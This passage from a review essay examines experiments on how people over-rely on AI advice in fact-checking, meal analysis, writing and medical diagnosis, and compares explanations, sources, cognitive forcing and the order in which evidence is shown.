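Dividing a decision into smaller questions makes it easier to check only if the reader has the means to answer them. The arithmetic students could check each step using what was on the screen and what they had learned at school. The fact-checkers depended on documents that sometimes lacked the answer. The car buyers could not test a statement that the photographs suggested a fair price without appraising the car themselves, which was their original task. Similarly, people in the ReasonDiag sessions dealt quickly with errors for which they had evidence but struggled with gaps in the logic.

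The experiments also differed in how often the AI was wrong: 90% of the time for the arithmetic solutions, 30% for the fact-checking verdicts and 25% for the car valuations. Looking for errors is useful when nearly every answer is wrong, and students who kept finding them had good reason to keep looking. When a system is rarely wrong, the same checking can introduce more errors than it corrects.

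He and colleagues suggest saving the step-by-step workflow for cases in which the AI has low confidence, but their experiment did not test this.

The instructions probably also mattered. The arithmetic students had to find errors and point to the faulty step. The fact-checkers and car buyers had to make a decision and could reject the AI's advice without saying what was wrong with it, and many of them rejected correct advice. No experiment here varied only the instructions, so it is hard to say how much of the difference they explain.

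A fact-checking system could borrow the idea by requiring users to name the sub-fact they dispute, and the passage that contradicts it, before they reject a verdict. A user checking the claim about Adrian Haynes would have found a sub-fact that the documents did not settle and no passage that contradicted it. She would have had a reason to look for another source, but not to call the claim false. The requirement could also do harm, because an experienced fact-checker may correctly sense that a verdict is wrong before she can say why.

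## Does evidence help more than an explanation?

A fact-checker can identify the passage that contradicts an AI's verdict only if she has opened the source documents. In one study, most people never clicked the source links under the AI's answers. In another, which showed short extracts on the same screen, almost everyone opened at least some of them. The links still did more than written explanations to stop people from accepting wrong answers, but explanations did more to get people to accept right ones. Which helps more therefore depends partly on how often the AI is right.

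### Links that most people did not open

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Each answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The explanations came from ChatGPT and the links from Perplexity, a search engine built on language models.

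The last column of the table is a projection from the two before it. It assumes that people would behave the same way if the AI were right 90% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Projected accuracy with a 90% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 69.2% |
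| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002), although the increase in acceptance of right answers was not significant by itself. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of their benefit when the AI was wrong.

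Sources alone are the best choice only for an AI that is wrong very often. Compared with sources alone, showing both an explanation and sources raised people's scores by 6.5 points when the AI was right and lowered them by 8.7 points when it was wrong, so showing both is better if the AI is right more than 57% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would score 90% by accepting every answer, and none of the projected scores comes close to that. But Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong, so participants' instincts often led them away from right answers.

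Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and only 45 did so on all four questions that had them. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time when they opened a source and 24.2% of the time when they had sources but opened none. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on each question (2.1 minutes against 1.1). Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because careful readers were more likely to open sources. After opening a source, people still accepted the AI's wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

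People checked sources more often when a researcher was watching. In a preliminary study where 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, they did so in 64% of cases, compared with 26% in the online experiment. One participant was asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. She accepted its answer at first, but corrected it after checking the sources.

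Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so a reader could catch those mistakes without opening anything. The one about Brazil answered "yes", but gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with contradictory explanations, and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred on only three questions, which may have differed in other ways too, but the 69.7% acceptance rate is still discouraging.

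### Documents on the same screen

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made the evidence easier to reach. They showed 208 online participants eight claims from professional fact-checking websites, each with a language model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two boxes on the same screen to read short extracts from the documents the model had used. This was much less reading than the nine documents per claim in the multi-step experiment.

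The researchers assigned about 70 people to each of three displays. One group saw only a sentence restating the model's verdict and certainty. The second saw a verdict explanation, which gave the reasons for the verdict and quoted the documents. The third saw an uncertainty explanation, which identified the passages that made the model more or less certain, including any that conflicted. The model was right about half of the claims, and its certainty was above 50% for half of its right verdicts and half of its wrong ones.

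One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The model classified this as false, with 31% certainty. The verdict explanation included an extract, according to which a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy within three years.

Participants chose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research", without having to say whether the claim was true. They then ticked the kinds of information they had based their decision on.

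| | No explanation | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Decisions based on evidence, by their own account | 67.8% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
| Right verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document. Across the groups, participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, the AI's explanation in 51.8%, its verdict in 41.1% and its certainty in 31.0%. They rated both kinds of written explanation as more helpful than the bare restatement.

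The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdicts. If we count using a correct verdict and researching a wrong one as the right choices, all three groups chose correctly 68% to 70% of the time. *Show me the evidence* gives no other measure of accuracy that would distinguish the groups.

Warren and colleagues' experiment is too small to establish their conclusion that explanations need not cause overreliance when people also have the evidence. Each group made only about 280 decisions on wrong verdicts. Even if every decision were independent, the results would be consistent with a verdict explanation lowering the use of wrong verdicts by 4 points or raising it by 12. More importantly, everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show whether evidence prevents the overreliance that explanations usually cause. Kim and colleagues varied both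 explanations and sources, and found that people with sources accepted more wrong answers when they also had an explanation.

The certainty score had a clearer effect. People used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty, although the score in this experiment did not indicate whether the verdict was right.

### Why people with explanations opened fewer documents

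The explanation groups opened fewer documents but reported using evidence about as often as everyone else, most likely because the explanations quoted it. For example, someone who had read the explanation about windmills had already seen the key sentence and had little to gain from opening the document. Warren and colleagues similarly suggest that an explanation, perhaps with one of the two documents, often gave people enough to decide.

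This saves time if the quotations are fair, but the reader depends on the model's choice of what to quote. Some participants did compare the two, and one wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the explanations did not show how the sources supported the answer, so readers had to open a web page and look for the relevant fact themselves.

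That extra work probably accounts for much of the difference between the two experiments in how often people looked at evidence. Warren and colleagues also asked people after every claim which information they had used, and listed "evidence" as an option, which may have reminded them to look at it.

In an older experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of help directly by having 80 online workers check claims with a language model's explanations or with passages from a search engine. When the explanations were wrong, the workers relied on them too heavily. Si and colleagues warned against substituting explanations for reading the passages, especially when a mistake would have serious consequences. The language models are now out of date and each group had only 16 people, but Kim and colleagues found the same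 weakness in a newer model's explanations.

### What "do more research" measures

Warren and colleagues first planned to ask participants whether each claim was true or false. In trial sessions, the first three people often focused on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation, because they could settle the claim by reading. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI. So when the evidence is short and relevant, the AI system may help most by finding it.

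The new question measured whether people were willing to use the AI's verdict, not whether they could judge the claim. Someone who chose "Do more research" may have thought that the AI was wrong, or only that two extracts were too little evidence. Choosing it also had no downside for participants, since they received a flat £4.50 and never had to do the research.

At work, researching doubtful verdicts would take time, but having that option could be very valuable. Suppose an AI system is right about 900 of 1,000 claims, and its users behave like the participants in this experiment. They would send 64 of the 100 wrong verdicts and 239 of the 900 right ones for more research. If the research always found the truth, 36 errors would remain and accuracy would rise from 90% to 96.4%. If users instead had to reverse every verdict they doubted, they would fix 64 errors but create 239, and accuracy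 would fall to 72.5%.

The benefit requires researching 303 claims, nearly four-fifths of which the AI had already got right. This still catches about twice as many errors as researching the same number of claims picked at random, which would catch only 30.

In a later version of the study, reprinted in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people used the AI's verdict in 50% of the decisions where they said they had used the evidence and in 64% of those where they said they had not. This suggests that evidence made people more critical, but the comparison does not separate right verdicts from wrong ones, so they may have become more cautious about both. They may also have turned to the evidence because they already doubted the verdict.

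### Evidence for both sides and no recommendation

In all of these designs, the AI gives an answer and the person looks for reasons to accept or reject it. Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes removing the answer. As Warren and colleagues describe his approach, called evaluative AI, the system gives evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one.

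For the claim about the GATS, such a system might cite Article II of the WTO's founding treaty as evidence that the claim is true. As evidence against the claim, it might point out that some WTO agreements bind only the members that have accepted them. The system would give the fact-checker no verdict to accept and no reason to favour one side before reading. She would have to establish that the GATS is not one of those optional agreements.

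She would have to do this for every claim, and she could not use the AI's track record. If the AI is right 90% of the time and she is right 80% of the time when she works from the evidence, withholding its answers makes her 10 percentage points less accurate than if she accepted them all. Withholding answers is more promising when a person with the evidence is at least as accurate as the AI.

Listing arguments on both sides may also make a settled question look open. The case against the GATS claim is weak, but a language model required to argue both sides will still produce arguments against it.

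There is little experimental evidence on whether evaluative AI works. Warren and colleagues describe it as theoretical research and note that few studies have tested the role of evidence. In the earlier pilot study with reviews, people did better overall with one-sided highlights than with highlights for both labels. Warren and colleagues also cite Si and colleagues' experiment as a sign that contrasting information can make people more critical of an AI's answer, but being more critical is not the same as being better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

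### When the evidence itself misleads

Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, distinguish three ways an answer can go wrong: the system misstates the material it retrieved, it retrieves the wrong material, or the material is itself wrong. A reader who opens the source has a good chance of catching only the first.

The conditions in Kim and colleagues' experiment favoured sources, because the links were mostly accurate even when Theta was wrong. Its mistakes therefore often conflicted with its own sources, and 45 participants wrote that they had overruled it because of such a conflict. But a system that takes a false statement from a bad web page will usually cite that page, and a reader who opens it will find the mistake confirmed. If half of a system's errors come from bad or missing sources, even a perfect reader with no knowledge of the subject can't catch more than half of them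 by checking the sources it supplies.

Lee and colleagues observed how much this knowledge matters. Their tool, VArify, answers questions using FoodAtlas, a database of links between foods, chemicals and diseases drawn from more than 155,000 scientific papers. It shows the retrieved links as a diagram and lets the user trace many of them back to a sentence in a paper. Six food scientists used it to answer three questions, including one about foods relevant to heart disease.

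One of them thought the diagram contained too few foods. She found that the search had looked for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition, and she got more results after correcting it. She also doubted a link showing that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound found in turmeric. The original paper described researchers injecting curcumin into the berries as an experimental treatment. A user without her training might have accepted both the short list and the curcumin link.

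Selective evidence can also mislead even when every extract is accurate. Warren and colleagues warn that a system could be very persuasive if it picked only the passages that suited its verdict or quoted them out of context. Their participants seemed fairly alert to this, but they had only two short extracts to read. Selective quoting would be much harder to notice in a long report.

People often judge evidence by who published it. Warren and colleagues removed the source names from the documents and told participants to assume that the documents were reasonably reliable. Participants complained that they could not fully trust documents without a named source, and some tried to guess the source from the format and language. Participants were most impressed by statistics, although they could not tell where the numbers came from.

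A familiar source name can be a useful shortcut for judging an answer, but a link can make an answer seem more credible even if nobody opens it. Several participants in Kim and colleagues' study wrote that the presence of sources made Theta's answers more believable. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people's average confidence in their own final answer was 5.4 out of 7 with links and 4.9 without, although they opened the links only 28% of the time.

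Warren and colleagues suspect that the names in the links helped people more in that experiment than the contents did. This may explain why people accepted more right answers, but not why they accepted fewer wrong ones, since a reputable name should have made wrong answers more convincing too.

The layout of evidence can have a similar effect. Before building VArify, Lee and colleagues gave five graduate students a simpler version that showed the AI's answer next to tables of the retrieved links. The researchers had planted errors in the system, such as swapped positive and negative correlations with disease, and warned participants that mistakes were possible. Participants tended to read the answer first and then search the tables for words that matched it. One relied on the table because "that's all we have to believe".

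They also misread the layout. They assumed that the rows were ordered by relevance and that repeated entries were more important, but the rows were sorted by type of relationship. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work by Li and colleagues in which even experts on this kind of database trusted wrong answers too much when the answers came with a helpful-looking diagram.

VArify tries to counter this by showing a summary of the evidence and the diagram before the answer. The answer appears only after the user ticks a box to confirm that she has reviewed them. One of the six food scientists found the sequence confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. A language model writes the summary, so an omission could lead the user to miss what she most needs to check. Lee and colleagues did not measure workload, time or the number of errors caught, so it is not known whether the design reduces overreliance.

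They also decided against giving each answer a single certainty score. The system calculates how closely a name in the question matches a name in the database, but "heart disease" closely resembles "pulmonary heart disease". A user who saw a high score beside the answer could easily have taken it to mean the answer was right.

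## Should people have to think before they accept advice?

The tick box in VArify is a mild form of cognitive forcing, and other designs require more of the user. In the experiment that introduced cognitive forcing to AI advice, people who had to think first accepted fewer wrong answers, but their overall accuracy barely changed.

### Four ways to make people think

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where many diagnostic errors happen because doctors settle too early on a familiar pattern, despite knowing enough to do better. Medical schools can warn doctors about this during training, and hospitals can interrupt them at the moment of decision with a checklist, a pause or a requirement to rule out another diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite evidence that the interruptions work better than the training. They adapted the interruptions to AI advice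 because they suspected that people form a general opinion of the system and then follow it out of habit, rarely weighing each recommendation and its explanation.

In the best-known design, the person records her own answer before she sees the AI's. If the two differ, she may be curious enough to read the explanation.

A second design makes the user wait for the advice. While she waits, she is likely to start forming an answer, which she can then compare with the AI's. She does not have to commit to her own answer.

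Advice can also stay hidden until the user asks for it. Users who have asked for advice have a reason to read it, and they may resist it less than advice they never wanted. Of the designs, this one does the least to make users think first, since they can request the advice as soon as the case appears.

A partial explanation appears immediately with the advice but leaves out some of the reasoning. For the claim about the GATS, the system might explain that any country joining the WTO accepts a set of agreements, without adding that the GATS is one of them. The fact-checker has to work out the missing step herself, and may find that she can't.

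### Carbohydrates on a plate

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three designs on 199 online participants. Each person looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Both choices came from lists of about ten ingredients. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 75% of the meals. On the others, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one. It listed the ingredients it had recognised, so participants could find the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

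Some participants worked without the AI, and others saw its advice and explanation immediately. Participants in the forcing designs saw the advice and explanation after giving their own answer, after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking a button. The table covers the first choice, which was the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
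| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong advice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers. But people still followed nearly half of the wrong advice, and they did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. On average, fewer than 50 people used each one, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

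Buçinca and colleagues had expected forcing to raise accuracy across all the meals, and it did not. The averages suggest why. A quarter of the advice was wrong, so the overall scores imply the following accuracy when the AI was right:

- Advice shown immediately: (56% − 0.25 × 8%) / 0.75 = 72%
- Forcing designs: (57% − 0.25 × 27%) / 0.75 = 67%

Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. These effects would cancel out if the AI were right 79% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 points. The estimate of the loss is rough, though, and with groups of this size the true loss could be close to zero.

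### Did people dislike the designs that helped them?

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence for it is weaker than this suggests. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but did not trust them significantly less, were about as willing to use them often, and found the task about equally difficult.

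The trade-off appears in the correlations instead. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust the system less, like it less and find the task harder. Forcing may have caused both the better answers and the lower ratings, but people who noticed the AI's mistakes may also have rated it lower for that reason than people who missed them.

### People who enjoy effortful thinking

"Need for cognition" is psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questionnaire items and split the participants at the median. The table shows what each half did when the AI was wrong.

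| | Higher need, immediate advice | Higher need, forcing | Lower need, immediate advice | Lower need, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Made both choices correctly | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

People with a higher need for cognition gained more from forcing on every measure. They were already doing better on the task overall, so Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing could widen the gap between users. However, they tested the two groups separately and did not report whether the gains differed significantly. On removing the right ingredient, the higher-need group gained 21 points and the lower-need group gained 17, a small difference.

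When advice appeared immediately, the half of participants who enjoy thinking followed wrong advice more often than the other half. The other half more often ignored the advice and picked a different wrong ingredient, without spotting more of the AI's errors.

The half with a higher need for cognition also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while the other half rated the two about the same. If users could turn forcing off, those who benefited most from it might be the first to do so. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who are less inclined to think hard might both accept and need a stricter design.

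### Leaving out part of the explanation

de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tested partial explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In another, 210 people corrected the spelling and grammar of short texts. The AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, and performance varied with people's need for cognition and with the difficulty of the task.

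Partial explanations have a practical advantage over the other forms of forcing because they need no delay or extra click. But they can omit the part that would have exposed an error. Vasconcelos and colleagues reduced overreliance without forcing by drawing complete routes through their mazes. If they had drawn only the first half of a route, participants could not have seen it cross a wall in the second half. Withholding part of an explanation makes more sense when readers can fill the gap from their own knowledge or from the case in front of them.

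### Questions about an AI's plan

All of these experiments used short tasks with definite answers. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on longer work, in which an AI system first writes a plan and then a draft that follows it. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the five plans contained a planted error (an incorrect step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft.

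Participants rated how ready the work was, answered any questions assigned to their group, then rated it again and wrote feedback for the AI. One group had to pick a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed. A "what if" group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

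People who answered the assumption questions overlooked the fewest planted errors, and those who answered the what-if questions overlooked the most, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). But neither group differed significantly from the people who answered no questions, so the experiment supports choosing assumption questions over what-if questions more strongly than it supports asking questions at all. The groups reported similar cognitive load. People found the two kinds of question together most helpful, although the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance.

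Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the assumption questions might help. One participant had skimmed the draft without knowing where to start. When the question sent her back to a particular step, she noticed that the AI had assumed access to information missing from the source material. Another participant complained that the what-if questions interrupted his thinking.

The paper also contradicts itself about accuracy, meaning how often people's feedback correctly identified an error or recognised that there was none. In the main results, the assumption group was the most accurate and the what-if group the least. An appendix adjusts for participants' characteristics and for the task, and its ranking is exactly the reverse:

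| Questions asked | People | Adjusted accuracy as published | Adjusted accuracy if right and wrong were swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 59 | 42% | 58% |
| None | 60 | 52% | 48% |
| What if | 50 | 58% | 42% |

The researchers probably coded right and wrong answers backwards in the adjusted analysis. The appendix also shows people doing better on the faulty plans than on the sound ones, the reverse of the main results. If the coding was correct, the assumption questions made people less accurate. Until Ghosh and colleagues resolve this, their experiment is weak support for forcing people to think before they accept advice.

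### When should the advice arrive?

Deciding before seeing advice makes people think, but it also changes which answer they encounter first. That could matter even if they thought equally hard either way, because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one encounters. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they made an initial decision before seeing an algorithm's recommendation.

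A person who sees the advice together with the case never learns what she would have answered alone. Seeing the advice before the evidence can also influence how she reads the evidence, as it did for the students who searched VArify's early tables for words matching the AI's answer.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of order with 278 people and four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants first rated each product from its description. They then saw an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of four actual reviews, in either order, and rated the product again after each. The researchers edited the summaries into positive and negative versions that covered the same features.

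The published estimates give the average shift towards the AI summary, in points on a five-point scale of attitudes to the product:

| AI summary | Seen before the reviews | Seen after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 |

On average, the summary moved people more than twice as far when it came before the reviews as when it came after them (0.89 points against 0.39). The reviews moved people about equally in either position. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

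In both orders, participants rated the product before they saw the summary. A negative summary still moved their ratings by about a point and a half, but reading the reviews first seems to have made them much more resistant. This fits the earlier point that a first answer helps little when people have too little evidence to form a real opinion, although Wang and colleagues had no group that skipped the first rating.

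The experiment measured influence, and people's ratings had no right answer. If the AI summary is accurate, showing it last may make decisions worse by weakening its influence. A real summary can also draw on far more than four reviews, and then it deserves more weight than the participants gave it when it came last.

People were not good at noticing the summary's influence. It swayed them more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 16%. A designer who asked users whether the AI had swayed them would probably underestimate its effect.

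In open-ended work, deciding first would mean writing a draft before seeing the AI's. In a study of 47 people, Welzel and Vincent (2026, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*) found that those who saw a complete AI answer wrote text closer to it in wording and sentiment. The study did not vary when the answer appeared, so it does not show whether drafting first would have kept the writing more independent. The AI's suggestions were all accurate, so staying close to them was not necessarily a mistake.

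### Objections to forcing

People who decide first may become anchored on their own answer instead of the AI's. However, a recorded answer makes any disagreement with the AI visible, and a designer worried about commitment can use a waiting period instead. In the meal experiment, waiting worked no better than deciding first. In the hiring experiment, everyone decided first and the AI's reasoning still swayed them, so a recorded answer can't have been very hard to give up. But neither experiment isolated how often people kept a wrong answer because they had recorded it.

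Forcing people to think can also lead them to reject right advice, as the estimated 5-point loss in the meal experiment suggests. If an AI were right 95% of the time, then at that experiment's rates, forcing would produce about one more correct answer in every 100 cases when the AI was wrong and about five fewer when it was right. It would still reduce harm if accepting a wrong answer were more than five times as bad as rejecting a right one. Buçinca and colleagues propose forcing people to think only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, but they did not test this. In the writing experiment, people who answered questions about the plan were no more likely to reject sound work, although the problem with the accuracy analysis makes this result uncertain too.

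Habituation is harder to study in a short experiment. People who have to tick a box or enter a first answer on every case may soon do it without thinking, just to reach the advice. Designers could vary the questions or ask for something that people can't supply without reading the case. Employers could also reward accuracy, since Vasconcelos and colleagues found that larger bonuses reduced overreliance. Participants in the writing experiment opened more assumption questions than they had to, which suggests that they took the questions seriously. But that experiment had only five tasks and lasted about an hour, and the meal experiment took about 15 minutes, so neither shows what people would do after a month.

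Buçinca and colleagues also excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. This is reasonable in an experiment, but it removes some of the people most likely to click through a forcing design without thinking. An employer's staff would still include such people.

The remaining objection is that waiting takes time. A 30-second wait adds more than eight hours to 1,000 cases. If waiting raised accuracy by one percentage point, the average difference in the meal experiment, people would make ten more correct decisions, each requiring 50 minutes of waiting. That difference was not statistically significant, so the true gain could be zero. But the time is not wasted if people spend it examining the case, which a careful user would do anyway. Buçinca and colleagues did not measure time, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the wait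 people used this way. Showing advice only on request avoids most of the delay, but it also lets a hurried user ask for the answer immediately.

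## Do the findings hold for professionals at work?

Most of the experiments described so far used paid online workers, who spent a short session on an unfamiliar task. Doctors and software engineers know their fields and have more to lose from a mistake, but they also have other work waiting. In experiments, professionals still followed wrong advice, although experience gave them some protection. Records from one software company show that people checked a smaller share of the work after AI tools increased its volume.

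### Heatmaps that exposed a faulty model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased AI system. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

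The clinicians diagnosed two patients without AI and six with an AI model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which marks the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with the AI.

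| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, but this improvement was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2). Even a 7.2-point recovery would leave clinicians about four points less accurate than they were alone.

Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this could infer that the prediction had a poor basis, but would learn nothing more about the patient's lungs. US regulatory guidance had called for explanations as a safeguard against this kind of error.

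These models are now dated, and the clinicians took part in 2022 and early 2023. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Highlighting the influential parts of the image raised this to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

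### How much does experience help?

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The researchers simulated the AI's suggestions, making the first ten correct to establish the system's credibility and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
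|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others, but still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with one. The table doesn't show how accurately the radiologists would have read the same images without AI, so part of each gap in accuracy may come from correct suggestions helping them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

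Junior staff may also find it harder to challenge AI advice. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of the 22 people interviewed worried about AI errors that sound confident. A surgeon said that when a confident answer is wrong, "a junior doctor may not feel able to question it."

### Radiologists and a language model's reasoning

A language model can give a doctor medical reasons, which she can judge better than a heatmap. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested such explanations with 101 US radiologists and 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists typed their diagnoses and had no upper time limit.

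One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five ranked diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers kept GPT-4's own mistakes and added none.

The table gives accuracy gains in percentage points over the group without AI. The last two columns show how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the list, this means the same diagnosis as GPT-4's first choice. These columns give ranges because the rate varied with whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

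| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain | Followed right diagnosis | Followed wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those who saw only the diagnosis, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 14.2.

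Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the diagnosis alone, and accepted somewhat more of the correct ones. GPT-4 also got one more of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step. Among the cases where its advice was equally right or wrong in all three formats, the reasoning had no significant advantage. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the advice was right, still favoured the reasoning.

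Doctors repeated GPT-4's errors most often when it gave a ranked list. The researchers suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. But GPT-4 got seven cases wrong in this format and four with step-by-step reasoning, and some of the extra errors may have been harder to spot.

GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, even though those who saw the reasoning rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses and less than 10% of right ones. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting wrong answers more than seven times as often as right ones would have been enough to improve on a model that was right four times as often as it was wrong. But a radiologist who rejected a wrong diagnosis still had to find the right one, and many evidently didn't.

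### From written cases to real consultations

In an earlier trial, published in 2024, access to a language model barely helped physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with the model scored a median of 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it, and took 519 seconds per case, compared with 565. Neither difference was significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

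*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement, and that most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks. In the paper's own experiment, physicians received suggestions while still questioning the patient in a simulated consultation, and they showed signs of overreliance. The timing may matter, since Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped more before doctors had formed a hypothesis than after.

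Evidence from real patients is scarcer and looks more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. The researchers found no consistent difference in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans between specialists who had the chatbot's assessments and those who didn't, and an automated classifier could barely tell the two groups' clinical notes apart. If the specialists had simply copied the assessments, their notes should have differed.

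This is evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but it is of little help in judging how they handled its mistakes. If the chatbot usually reached the conclusion a doctor would have reached anyway, copying it would not show up in the results. A few harmful errors could also go undetected among many ordinary consultations.

### Code review after output doubled

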